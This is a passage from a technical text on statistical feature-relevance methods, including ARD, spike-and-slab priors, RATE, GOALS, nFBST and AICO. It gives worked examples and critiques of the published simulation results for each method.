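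The amplitude cancels, so the length-scale reflects how quickly the function bends relative to its slope. A straight line has no curvature, so the kernel can approximate one, however steep, only with a long length-scale and a large amplitude. Multiplying both by ten leaves the slope unchanged, so the data only weakly constrain how long the length-scale should be.

One of Tipping's experiments shows that a length-scale can be misleading on its own. He fitted $\sin(x_1)/x_1 + 0.1x_2$ from 100 noisy examples, using a kernel with one inverse-squared scale per input plus separate terms, including linear ones. The fitted scale parameter was about 500 times larger for $x_1$ than for $x_2$, because a linear term with a weight of 0.102 had captured the effect of $x_2$. Yet if both inputs are spread evenly from −10 to 10, $x_2$ accounts for nearly three quarters of the variation in the function.

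### Eight equally relevant inputs

Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, measured this bias directly. They generated outcomes as a sum of eight sine functions, one per input, plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.3:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{8} A_j \sin(\phi_j x_j) + \varepsilon$$

The frequencies $\phi_j$ were equally spaced from $\pi/10$ to $\pi$, so the first function is almost a straight line over the range of the data and the eighth completes a full wave. The researchers chose each $A_j$ to give its function a variance of 1. All eight inputs therefore contribute equally to the variation in the outcome, and a method that measures this contribution should give them equal scores.

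The test had two versions, one with inputs distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 and one with normally distributed inputs with standard deviation 0.4. For each version, Paananen and colleagues generated 200 datasets of 300 training points, fitted a Gaussian process to each by maximising the evidence, and averaged the scores. With uniform inputs, ARD scored about half of the inputs near zero, although all eight mattered equally. The inputs whose functions were closest to linear scored lowest.

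They proposed two alternatives, which use the fitted model's predictions instead of its length-scales. The KL method moves each training point a small distance $\Delta$ along one feature and measures how much the predictive distribution changes. Its measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The score is the average over the $n$ training points:

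$$\text{KL}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\Delta}\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y_* \mid x^{(i)}) \,\|\, p(y_* \mid x^{(i)} + \Delta_j)\big)}$$

If the noise is normal and the predictive variance is constant, this is approximately the average steepness of the prediction divided by its standard deviation. (Relative centrality also uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but compares distributions of feature effects.)

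The VAR method covers larger changes. For each training point, it holds the other features fixed, lets feature $j$ vary as it plausibly would given those values, and computes the variance of the mean prediction $\bar f$:

$$\text{VAR}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Var}\big[\bar f(x_j, x_{-j}^{(i)})\big], \qquad x_j \sim p(x_j \mid x_{-j}^{(i)})$$

To find the plausible values, the method treats the features as jointly normal.

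With normal inputs, KL and VAR gave all eight features almost equal scores. With uniform inputs, both still favoured the more curved functions, but much less than ARD did. For KL, the slopes of the true functions help to explain the difference. The first function's average steepness is 61% of the eighth's under uniform inputs and 84% under normal ones, even though their variances are equal. VAR had an advantage with normal inputs because it assumes that inputs are normal. When Paananen and colleagues added 42 irrelevant inputs, ARD again favoured the curved functions more than KL and VAR did.

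They also refitted models on five real datasets using only the top-ranked features. The features chosen by KL and VAR predicted better than ARD's, most clearly when the model could use only three or four. Their rankings also tended to vary less. Across 50 random training sets drawn from data on Boston house prices, KL and VAR usually ranked the same feature first, while ARD's top feature varied. ARD needs no extra computation once the model is fitted, whereas KL and VAR require predictions for every feature at every training point. Paananen and colleagues consider this extra computation modest and advise against interpreting a length-scale as predictive relevance.

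For the model $f = S - D$, VAR gives 1 to the test reading, 0.5 to the drift and 0 to the other two features. Refitting without each feature raises the mean squared error by the same amounts, because for a linear model both quantities equal the squared weight times the feature's variance given the others. Unless the clinic rescales the reading and the drift first, KL gives them the same score, since $f$ is equally steep in both.

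### Newer tests with known answers

Later tests have added interactions between features. Chicchi, Buffoni and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Input Feature Relevance via Spectral Neural Networks*, describe a non-Bayesian method related to ARD. They write each weight leaving input $i$ as $\lambda_i \psi_{ji}$, so that $\lambda_i$ scales all of them, and penalise large values of $\lambda_i$ during training. They score each input by the size of $\lambda_i$, adjusted for the size of its $\psi_{ji}$ terms.

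In one test by Chicchi and colleagues, a network had to tell two classes apart using four pairs of features and two features of pure noise. In the first class, both members of a pair were equal. In the second, the sign of one member flipped with a probability that differed between pairs. No single feature carries information about the class, so all ten are marginally null, like the two coins in the XOR example. After training, both members of each pair had the same score, pairs with a higher flipping probability scored higher, and the noise features scored zero. Averaged over ten runs, the ranking therefore matched how the data had been built.

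*Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) tests whether a ranking can identify the interactions themselves. Functional ANOVA splits a function into parts that depend on one feature, on two features together, and so on. The paper's Bayesian network, Bayesian-TPNN, scores each part by its typical size. On artificial functions with known parts, it separated the real parts from the absent ones better overall than two non-Bayesian networks. Those two were left out of the test on three-way interactions because they would have needed 19,600 component networks. Both this test and the one by Paananen and colleagues generate the outcome from the inputs, so the relevant inputs are also its causes. Chicchi and colleagues chose the class first and generated the features from it. One member of each pair was an effect of the class, like the clinic's test reading, and the other only influenced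 that effect, like the drift. Neither member caused the class, yet the pairs with the highest flipping probabilities ranked highest. A good result in either kind of test therefore doesn't show that a method can tell causes from effects.

### Spike-and-slab priors

A spike-and-slab prior puts some probability on a weight being exactly zero. Each feature has a switch $\gamma_j$, which is on with prior probability $\rho$:

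$$w_j = 0 \ \text{ if } \gamma_j = 0, \qquad w_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2) \ \text{ if } \gamma_j = 1$$

The spike is the probability at zero, and the slab is the broad normal distribution. The posterior inclusion probability $P(\gamma_j = 1 \mid \text{data})$ is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the feature subsets that contain feature $j$. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so programs usually sample subsets in proportion to their posterior probability and count how often each feature appears.

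With uncorrelated features and a noise variance of 1, the calculation is short. If the least-squares estimate is $z$ standard errors from zero, the data multiply the odds of inclusion by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + n\tau^2}} \exp\left(\frac{z^2}{2} \cdot \frac{n\tau^2}{1 + n\tau^2}\right)$$

The table compares the two methods for 100 cases, with $\rho = 1/2$ and $\tau^2 = 1$.

| Least-squares estimate | Standard errors from zero | ARD precision | ARD weight | Inclusion probability |
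|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.17 | 0.48 | above 99.99% |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 80 | 0.083 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | ∞ | 0 | 10% |

ARD keeps the middle feature, but under the spike-and-slab prior the feature is probably irrelevant, with an inclusion probability of 23% from 100 cases and $\rho = 1/2$. If there were 10,000 cases and the estimate were still 1.5 standard errors from zero, that probability would fall to 3%, while ARD would still keep the feature. With 100 cases, lowering $\rho$ to 1/10 also reduces the probability to about 3%.

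An inclusion probability measures how strong the evidence is that a weight is nonzero, not how large it is. With a million cases, a true weight of 0.01 would have an inclusion probability of almost 1. In the test-reading example, the reading and the drift would both have inclusion probabilities near 1 in a large sample, so the probabilities would separate them from the other two features but would not show whether the reading or the drift matters more.

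Some analysts compute a probability from ARD instead. *Bayesian and Classical Feature Ranking for Interpretable BLDC Fault Diagnosis* (2026), on faults in brushless electric motors, fits a logistic regression with an ARD prior and ranks features by the posterior probability that a weight's absolute value exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$. This score resembles an inclusion probability but can be very different. For the middle feature in the table, with the precision fixed at 80, the score is 71% if $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and 94% if it is 0.01, while the inclusion probability is 23%. ARD's posterior has no spike at zero for a feature that it keeps, so the score approaches 100% as the threshold shrinks, even for an irrelevant feature.

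Spike-and-slab priors also exist for Gaussian processes, but the sampling makes them expensive there, and Paananen and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

### Duplicate features

Suppose again that the clinic logs the drift twice, as $D_1$ and $D_2$. Tipping points out that with two identical columns, the evidence depends only on the sum of their prior variances, $1/\alpha_1 + 1/\alpha_2$. For the drift, the evidence is highest when this sum is about 1. Precisions of 1 and infinity give that sum and put all the weight on the first copy, while precisions of 2 and 2 give the same sum and split the weight equally. Infinitely many solutions lie in between, and they all make the same predictions.

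The algorithm therefore determines the ranking. If both copies start with the same precision and MacKay's rule updates them together, they stay equal and share the weight. If the program instead applies Faul and Tipping's closed-form rule to one copy at a time, the first copy gets all the weight. For the second, $q^2$ then equals $s$, so its precision goes to infinity. Listing the columns in a different order could change which copy of the drift log ranks first and which appears irrelevant.

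A spike-and-slab prior treats the copies alike but divides the probability between them. A model with $D_1$ fits the data exactly as well as a model with $D_2$, and a model with both predicts no better. In a large sample with a little noise in the recorded severities, and with $\tau^2 = 1$, each copy gets an inclusion probability of about 66% if $\rho$ is 1/2 and 52% if $\rho$ is 1/10. The original drift feature would have had an inclusion probability close to 100%. With ten copies and a very small $\rho$, each would get little more than 10%, and a rule that kept only features above 50% would discard them all.

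The alternatives to ARD have the same difficulty. VAR's score for each copy approaches zero as the copies become identical, because the value of one nearly determines the value of the other. KL gives each copy half the original drift's score if the model splits the weight equally.

With a spike-and-slab prior, the analyst can instead compute the probability that the model includes at least one copy, which stays close to 100% for the drift. To do this, the analyst must decide in advance which features form a group. Exact copies are easy to find, but features that only partly overlap are harder to group. For instance, the test reading and exposure have a correlation of 0.58, but grouping them would combine an effect of the disease with the disease's cause.

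## Relative centrality: ranking from the posterior distribution of effects

ARD and spike-and-slab priors build relevance into the model, as a precision or a switch for each feature. Many flexible Bayesian models, such as a Gaussian process with a single length-scale for all its inputs, have no parameter that belongs to one feature. Crawford, Flaxman and colleagues (2018) proposed relative centrality (RATE), a relevance score for such models, in *Variable Prioritization in Nonlinear Black Box Methods*. RATE requires only draws of the fitted function from its posterior distribution. They developed it for geneticists, who search among thousands of DNA variants for the few that influence a trait and suspect that some act only in combination.

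### From fitted functions to effects

A draw from the posterior gives a vector $f$, which contains the function's value at each of the $n$ training cases. The analyst then runs a linear regression of these values on the features. The resulting coefficients are the effect size analogues:

$$\tilde\beta = X^{\dagger} f$$

Here $X$ is the table of feature values, with one row per case, and $X^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares coefficients even when $X$ has no ordinary inverse. Repeating this calculation for thousands of draws (Crawford and colleagues used 10,000) gives an approximate posterior distribution for the effects.

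The effects are the fitted function's weights if it is linear, but if it is curved, they describe only its best linear approximation. For example, a feature that enters as $x^2$, with values spread symmetrically around zero, has an effect of zero.

An analyst could stop here and rank the features by the size of their effects. Crawford and colleagues wanted a score that also reflects how the effects depend on each other. They set one effect to zero and measure how far the joint distribution of the others, $\tilde\beta_{-j}$, moves:

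$$\text{KLD}_j = \int p(\tilde\beta_{-j}) \log \frac{p(\tilde\beta_{-j})}{p(\tilde\beta_{-j} \mid \tilde\beta_j = 0)}\, d\tilde\beta_{-j}, \qquad \text{RATE}_j = \frac{\text{KLD}_j}{\sum_k \text{KLD}_k}$$

The scores of the $p$ features add up to 1. If every feature were equally central, each would score $1/p$, so Crawford and colleagues flag the features that score more than $1/p$.

### The closed form

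The integral has an exact solution if the effects have a normal posterior, with mean $\mu$, covariance matrix $\Omega$ and precision matrix $\Lambda = \Omega^{-1}$:

$$\text{KLD}_j = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\operatorname{tr}(\Omega_{-j}\Lambda_{-j}) - \log|\Omega_{-j}\Lambda_{-j}| - (p-1) + \delta_j\mu_j^2\Big], \qquad \delta_j = \lambda_{-j}^{\top}\Lambda_{-j}^{-1}\lambda_{-j}$$

The subscript $-j$ on a matrix means that row and column $j$ are missing, and $\lambda_{-j}$ is column $j$ of $\Lambda$ without its own diagonal entry. Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance*, drop everything except the last term. They argue that the rest is nearly the same for every feature when there are many of them:

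$$\text{KLD}_j \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_j\mu_j^2$$

Some algebra makes the formula easier to read. Let $\omega_j$ be the posterior variance of effect $j$, and let $R_j^2$ be the fraction of that variance that the other effects account for. With $r_j = R_j^2/(1-R_j^2)$, the full expression becomes

$$\text{KLD}_j = \frac{1}{2}\left[r_j\,\frac{\mu_j^2}{\omega_j} + r_j - \log(1 + r_j)\right]$$

The approximation keeps only the first term in the brackets. That term is the product of $\mu_j^2/\omega_j$, which measures the evidence that the effect is nonzero, and $r_j$, which measures how closely the effect is tied to the others. Changing a feature's units changes neither factor, so for a given fitted function RATE, unlike ARD, does not depend on the units.

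### The test-reading example

As an example calculated for this text, suppose the clinic fits a Bayesian linear regression to 100 cases, using a flat prior, and the recorded severities have noise with variance 1. Suppose also that the sample is perfectly typical, so the posterior means of the effects are exactly the weights of $S - D$: 0 for exposure, 1 for the test reading, −1 for the drift and 0 for the unrelated variable.

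Setting the drift's effect to zero changes the expected effect of the reading from 1 to 0.5 and that of exposure from 0 to 0.5. These are the weights of $(C + S)/2$, the best model without the drift. Setting the reading's effect to zero raises the expected effect of exposure to 1 and reduces that of the drift to 0, which gives the best model without the reading. In a linear regression of this kind, conditioning on a zero effect is equivalent to refitting without the feature, and RATE measures how much the other weights change.

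The approximate divergences are 100 for the reading and 25 for the drift, so their RATE scores are 80% and 20%. With four features the cut-off is 25%, so the drift falls below it, although its weight is as large as the reading's and the model can't predict severity exactly without it.

Earlier scores help explain this result. In the linear case, the approximate divergence is proportional to half the feature's permutation importance, minus the increase in loss from refitting the model without it. For the reading this is 3 − 1 = 2, and for the drift it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The difference is the part of the loss that the other features can make up, so a feature they cannot replace at all scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

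Suppose the clinic predicted $Y + 5N$ instead of $Y$. The variable $N$ would now account for most of the variation in the outcome, but it is independent of the other features, so $r_N$ and its RATE score would both be zero. In a real sample, chance correlations keep $r_N$ slightly above zero, and the score of $N$ would typically fall from roughly 20% with 100 cases to well under 1% with 10,000.

Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence is zero exactly when an effect is independent of the others, and they take this to mean that the variant is not a key explanatory variable relative to the rest. That interpretation is doubtful for a variable like $N$. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues write that RATE will still identify a feature that is associated with the outcome but does not covary significantly with other features. By their formula, this holds only if some dependence remains.

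### The genetic association study

In their first demonstration, Crawford and colleagues generated 25 independent variants for 2,000 simulated individuals and made the last three account for 60% of the variation in a trait. RATE ranked those three highest. It probably helped that the variants were correlated only by chance, because if such correlations are about equally weak for every variant, the evidence for each effect decides the ranking. When the researchers set the top variant's effect to zero and recomputed the scores, the other two causal variants ranked highest. Once all three effects were set to zero, the remaining scores were nearly equal.

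They also gave all 25 variants the same effect, and the scores were again close to uniform. RATE therefore gives similar results whether every feature matters equally or none matters. Its null hypothesis is that the features are equally important, unlike the five nulls described earlier.

A larger test used real DNA from 2,938 people, with 5,747 variants on chromosome 22, and simulated traits. In each of 100 datasets, 30 randomly chosen variants were causal and accounted for 30% of the trait's variation. Their influence was entirely additive in half of the settings, while in the rest, 50% of it came from interactions between a group of five and a group of 25. In some scenarios, the trait also depended on ancestry, represented by the main axes of variation in the DNA, so ancestry was a common cause of the trait and the variants.

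The simplest method, which tests each variant separately, performed best without the ancestry effect. When the effect was included, RATE found more of the causal variants at a given false positive rate than single-variant tests, spike-and-slab regression and two penalised regressions.

Crawford and colleagues also compared cut-offs. With five axes of ancestry and purely additive effects, 78% of the causal variants had RATE scores above $1/p$, 37% had spike-and-slab inclusion probabilities above 50%, and 46% passed single-variant tests with a strict correction for the number of tests. When half of the influence came from interactions, the figures were 72%, 24% and 32%. RATE did better partly because its cut-off is lenient. The average score is always $1/p$, so some features must exceed it unless all of them tie, even in pure noise. The researchers accept that their rule may produce slightly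 more false positives.

They then applied RATE to real traits in plants and mice. For six chemical traits in 403 *Arabidopsis* plants, its results were similar to those of single-variant tests, and a separate analysis indicated that most of the genetic variation in these traits was additive. In about 2,000 mice with some 10,000 variants, RATE picked out a region of chromosome 1 for HDL cholesterol that contains a gene already linked to HDL cholesterol. Such matches are encouraging, but nobody has a complete list of the variants that influence these traits, so we can't tell how many of the other high-ranked variants are false positives.

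### Neural networks and the covariance projection

Ish-Horowicz and colleagues extended RATE to neural networks. A full posterior over every weight in a network is expensive, so they treat only the last layer as uncertain. Training fixes the earlier layers at single values, which turn each case into a list of hidden activations. If $H$ is the table of these activations, $w$ the last layer's weights and $b$ a constant, the network's output before any final transformation is

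$$f = Hw + b, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(m, V)$$

The method approximates the posterior of $w$ by independent normal distributions, so $V$ is diagonal. Because $f$ is linear in $w$, it is also normal, with mean $Hm + b$ and covariance $HVH^{\top}$, and RATE's closed form still applies. This saves a great deal of computation, but the posterior omits uncertainty about the earlier layers.

They also replaced the projection. Least-squares coefficients become unstable when features are highly correlated, as neighbouring pixels in an image often are. The new effect is the covariance between each feature and the fitted values, computed one feature at a time:

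$$\tilde\beta_j = \operatorname{cov}(x_j, f)$$

Two nearly identical features now get nearly identical effects. To demonstrate the advantage, Ish-Horowicz and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.999 and an outcome $y = 2x_1 - 2x_2$ plus noise with variance 1. They generated 5,000 cases and repeated this 100 times. The least-squares coefficients varied widely between repetitions, while the covariances stayed close to zero. The researchers consider zero the right answer because the two effects nearly cancel when the features move together.

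Zero is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know what a model relies on. If a model has learned $2x_1 - 2x_2$, changing either input by 1 changes its output by 2. The least-squares estimates are noisy here, but their standard error is only about 0.32, compared with true values of 2 and −2.

The covariance projection moves RATE towards the marginal null. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues show that ranking features by these covariances gives the same order as testing each feature separately for a linear association with the fitted values, which holds if the features have equal variances. The covariances are also the scores that Pattern computes, the method that did well on the suppressor benchmark. In the test-reading example, the two projections give very different results:

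| Feature | Pseudo-inverse effect | RATE | Covariance effect | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, $C$ | 0 | 0% | 1 | 27% |
| Test reading, $S$ | 1 | 80% | 2 | 73% |
| Drift, $D$ | −1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| Unrelated variable, $N$ | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

These figures were again calculated for this text, using the approximation and the same 100 cases. Under the covariance projection, drift scores zero although the model relies on it. Exposure, which the model does not use, scores 27% and passes the 25% cut-off. Exposure is the one recorded cause of the disease, but it passes because it correlates with the output, and the test reading scores much higher for the same reason.

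The approximation drops the term $r_j - \log(1+r_j)$, which does not depend on the size of the effect and so can be positive when the effect is zero. In this example, the term would raise the drift's score only to about 0.08%. But if the clinic kept a second drift log that differed from the first only by a recording error with variance 0.001, each log would predict the other almost perfectly, and $r_j$ would be about 1,000 for both. The full formula would then give each log a divergence of about 497, compared with 134 for the test reading, while the approximation would still give both logs zero. The dropped term can therefore reverse a ranking when some features are near-copies of each other, which is the situation the covariance projection was meant to handle.

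A related problem arises when there are more features than random weights. If the last layer has 16 weights and the data have 100 features, those weights determine all 100 effects, so $\Omega$ has no inverse. Fixing one effect generally restricts the others so tightly that the exact divergence is infinite. Any finite score depends partly on how the program approximates the inverse.

### A simulation with 100 features

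Ish-Horowicz and colleagues tested the extended method on artificial data in which 30 of 100 features were causal, split into three groups of ten. All 30 had additive effects, and each feature in the first group also interacted with each feature in the second. The additive effects and the interactions each explained 30% of the variation in the outcome, and noise explained the other 40%. For classification, they converted the outcome to a yes-or-no label and flipped 10% of the labels at random.

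For each of four sample sizes, they generated 25 datasets and trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units on 70% of the cases. They compared RATE with two mimics, tree models trained to reproduce the network's predictions. One was a random forest and the other used boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. Both mimics ranked features by mean decrease in impurity. The table gives the median AUC, the probability that a causal feature outranks a non-causal one.

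| Task and method | 3,000 cases | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression: RATE | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Regression: boosted mimic | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Regression: random-forest mimic | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Classification: RATE | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Classification: boosted mimic | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Classification: random-forest mimic | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

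The boosted mimic matched or beat RATE in every column, although their 95% intervals overlap throughout. It also took about a hundred times as long as RATE, because the researchers had to tune its settings by cross-validation, whereas RATE has no settings to tune. In the current program, the computation RATE needs grows with the fourth power of the number of features, which limits it to roughly 10,000 features.

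The scores depend on the network as well as on the ranking method. With 3,000 cases, the classification network predicted poorly, so no ranking of its inputs could do much better than chance. The random-forest mimic's decline in regression is harder to explain, since it had more data to learn from. Its results varied widely between datasets, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.93 at the largest size. On a separate film-review task, the random forest copied the network badly and gave 918 of the 1,000 words a score of zero.

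The design also suits the covariance projection, because every interacting feature has an additive effect of its own and so usually covaries with the outcome. As in the test with eight sine functions, none of the features is an effect of the outcome, so a high AUC shows only that RATE can separate causes from irrelevant features.

The images of handwritten digits had no ground truth for which pixels mattered, so the researchers shuffled the top-ranked pixels and recorded how fast the network's accuracy fell. Gradient-based scores were better than RATE at finding the pixels the network depended on when the task was to tell zeros from ones, but RATE was among the three best methods when the task was to tell odd digits from even ones.

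Ish-Horowicz and colleagues also extended RATE to groups of features by setting all the effects in a group to zero together. In the mouse data, they grouped the variants into 3,749 genes and flagged those that scored above 1/3,749, which is again the average score. RATE flagged 49 genes for body mass index and 44 for HDL cholesterol, compared with 33 and 24 for a random-forest mimic and 11 and 5 for a penalised linear one. The number of genes above the average is weak evidence of accuracy, although the paper presents the larger numbers as a success and many of the genes do have known links to the traits.

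### GOALS

Winn-Nuñez, Griffin and Crawford, who also led the original RATE paper, criticise RATE and propose a replacement in *A Simple Approach for Local and Global Variable Importance* (2023). They object that the linear projection misses effects with no linear component, and that RATE rarely produces uniform scores on pure noise, because some feature always looks more important than the others by chance. They also argue that the cut-off $1/p$ approaches zero as features are added, so that eventually every feature counts as important. This last objection is overstated, because the scores always add up to 1, so their average is $1/p$ and they cannot all exceed it.

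Their measure, the "GlObal And Local Score" or GOALS, has no projection. It adds a constant $\xi$ to one feature in every case, leaves the other features alone, and records the change in the fitted function:

$$\delta_i^{(j)} = f(x_i) - f(x_i + \xi^{(j)})$$

Here $\xi^{(j)}$ is $\xi$ for feature $j$ and zero for the others (this $\delta$ is unrelated to the one in RATE). The values for single cases are local scores, and their average is the global score. For a Gaussian process, both follow directly from the posterior mean. With 500 features and 1,000 cases, RATE took 60 seconds on a 30-node cluster and GOALS took one second.

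For the clinic's model with $\xi = 1$, GOALS gives −1 to the test reading, 1 to the drift and 0 to the other two features. A nonzero score means that editing the feature changes the output on average, so GOALS shows reliance much more directly than RATE does. Like the KL method, GOALS gives the reading and the drift equal magnitudes, and the comparison between them depends on their units.

Winn-Nuñez and colleagues compared the two measures on artificial data with 25 features. Both identified causal features that had additive effects as well as interactions. When features acted only through interactions, GOALS missed fewer of them but made slightly more false discoveries. This advantage is harder to explain than the paper suggests, because if the fitted function contains the product $x_1x_2$, adding $\xi$ to $x_1$ changes the output by $\xi x_2$, which is positive in some cases and negative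 in others. The features were centred on zero, so these changes cancel in the global average. The comparison also used zero as the cut-off for GOALS, although an estimated average is almost never exactly zero. The paper leaves a significance threshold for GOALS to later work.

The local scores do not have this cancellation problem. In another simulation, one feature affected the outcome in only half the cases, and its local scores formed two separate clusters that an average would have hidden.

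In tests on the chromosome 22 data with 30 causal variants, GOALS did better than two penalised regressions and three tree-based methods in every scenario, and about as well as RATE and single-variant tests. But GOALS and RATE sometimes disagreed on the mouse data, even though the researchers applied both to a Gaussian process. Their top ten variants overlapped by 90% for the percentage of CD8+ immune cells but by only 30% for body weight. For HDL cholesterol, RATE's top ten lay mainly in two genes on chromosomes 1 and X, while GOALS's involved 13 relevant genes on five chromosomes. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues suggest that GOALS found variants with mainly non-additive effects, but the mouse data cannot confirm this.

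## Statistical significance and false discoveries

RATE flags every feature that scores above average, and GOALS has no tested cut-off, so neither method limits how often it flags irrelevant features. Statistical tests are meant to provide such a limit, but any guarantee about a test's error rate applies only to its null hypothesis.

### Significance and importance

The importance of an effect is its size. An effect is statistically significant when the data would be surprising if the true effect were zero. The usual measure of surprise is the p-value, the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one when the true effect is zero.

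Suppose a feature with variance 1 has a true weight of 0.01 in a linear model, and the noise also has variance 1. The feature accounts for about 0.01% of the variation in the outcome. The table shows what happens as the sample grows, assuming the estimate equals the true weight.

| Cases | Standard error | Estimate in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.32 |
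| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 | $1.5 \times 10^{-23}$ |

The feature is equally trivial in all three rows, but with a million cases its effect is highly significant. Conversely, with only nine cases, an estimated weight of 0.5 has a p-value of 0.13, although a true weight of that size would account for a fifth of the variation.

If an analyst tests 1,000 irrelevant features at the 5% level, about 50 will pass by chance. If 20 relevant features also pass, about 50 of the 70 reported features are false discoveries. Some methods therefore control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of irrelevant features among those reported.

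### Evidence from the posterior: nFBST

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, describe a test called nFBST. They fit a Bayesian neural network and choose a measure $\eta$ of a feature's effect, such as the slope of the network's output along that feature at one case. The null hypothesis is $\eta = 0$. The posterior distribution of the network's parameters implies a posterior distribution for $\eta$, and the test asks how much of that distribution lies at values more plausible than zero:

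$$\Psi_0 = \{\eta : p(\eta \mid \text{data}) > p(0 \mid \text{data})\}, \qquad \text{Ev}(H_0) = 1 - \int_{\Psi_0} p(\eta \mid \text{data})\, d\eta$$

Suppose the posterior of $\eta$ is normal, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Every value between 0 and 0.4 has a higher posterior density than $\eta = 0$ does. This interval contains 95.4% of the probability, so the evidence value is 0.046, which counts against the null.

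The exact posterior of a large network cannot feasibly be computed, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with independent normal distributions for the parameters. They draw parameter values from this approximation, compute $\eta$ for each draw, and smooth the results to estimate the density of $\eta$. The evidence value is the fraction of draws whose estimated density is no higher than the density at zero. To assess the feature as a whole, they compute an evidence value for every case and take a quantile, in practice the median.

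When the posterior is normal, the evidence value equals the two-sided p-value for an estimate of the same size and standard error. A value near 1 means only that zero is among the most plausible values. A network with priors centred on zero would also give a value near 1 before being fitted to any data. The evidence value also depends on how the analyst expresses the effect. If a weight $\beta$ has a normal posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the evidence value for $\beta = 0$ is below one in a million. But the density of $\beta^2$ is infinite at zero, so the exact evidence value for $\beta^2 = 0$ is 1, although the two hypotheses are the same.

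Liu and colleagues report a proof that, under certain constraints, the evidence value for an insignificant feature converges to 1 as the sample grows. This can't hold in general, because in an ordinary linear regression with a flat prior, the value for an irrelevant feature is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size.

Their simulations used 100 independent features and a randomly generated neural network whose output did not depend on the last 50. With 10,000 cases, all four versions of nFBST separated the two halves perfectly, even when the fitted network had a different number of hidden units from the true one. The best of three classical tests, the t-test, had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.89. (F1 combines the share of reported features that are relevant with the share of relevant features that are reported, and its maximum is 1.) With 1,000 cases, nFBST's F1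 scores fell to between 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.67 to 0.68 for the classical tests. At this smaller sample size, 15% to 20% of the features that nFBST reported were irrelevant.

In a smaller example, the outcome included $\cos(x_3)$ and $0.1x_6$ among its terms, while $x_7$ had no effect. The gradient version of the test gave evidence values of 0.64 for $x_7$ and 0.28 for $x_6$, so a 5% cut-off would have missed the tiny but real effect of $x_6$. The overall value for $x_3$ was 0.01, but the values for single cases were close to 1 where $x_3$ was near zero. This is correct for a test of the slope at one point, because the cosine is flat there.

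### Testing a fixed model: AICO

nFBST is meant to describe the process that generated the data. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, instead test whether a feature contributes to the performance of one trained model. The analyst keeps the model fixed and uses test cases that played no part in its training. In each case, the analyst replaces the feature's value with a reference value $v_j$, usually its average in the training data, and records the change in the loss $L$:

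$$\Delta_i = L\big(f(x_i \text{ with } x_{ij} = v_j),\, y_i\big) - L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The null hypothesis is that the median of these changes is zero or less, meaning that hiding the feature makes the prediction worse in no more than half of cases. In the worst case under the null, the number of positive changes has the same distribution as the number of heads in tosses of a fair coin. With 100 test cases and a 5% level, the test rejects the null if at least 59 changes are positive. If exactly 58 are positive, it rejects at random with probability of about one quarter, which makes the highest possible false rejection rate exactly 5%.

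AICO's assumptions are mild. The changes must be independent across test cases, given the training data, and must have a continuous distribution with a single median. AICO sets no conditions on the model or on how the features are distributed.

The median change also serves as the importance score, so AICO reports significance and importance separately. Giesecke and colleagues applied AICO to a model that predicts default among 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan. Age had a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but its median effect on the loss was only 0.0004. The median effect of the latest repayment status was 0.150, roughly 400 times as large. Both features are significant at the 1% level, so a list of significant features alone would hide this difference.

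A test of the median can miss a feature that matters greatly for only a minority of cases. The earlier model, for example, ignores age below 60. If most patients are younger than that, hiding age leaves most predictions unchanged. The median effect is then zero, so AICO does not report age, even if age dominates the predictions for older patients.

The scores also depend on the reference values. In an artificial regression task with 19 features, features 9 and 12 both had a coefficient of 5, but their median effects were 25.0 and 12.9. Feature 9 takes only the values 0 and 1, and AICO hides such a feature by switching it to the other value, which moves the prediction by the full 5. It hides feature 12 by substituting the average, which is fairly close to most of the feature's values. AICO therefore ranked feature 9 first, while the eight other measures in the comparison ranked it sixth or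 seventh.

The outcome in this task depended on 12 of the 19 features, through terms including squares, interactions and a sine wave. Giesecke and colleagues trained a neural network on a million cases and tested it on 500,000. In all ten repetitions, AICO selected the 12 relevant features and none of the other seven. Three other tests, including LOCO, also selected the 12 but occasionally included irrelevant features.

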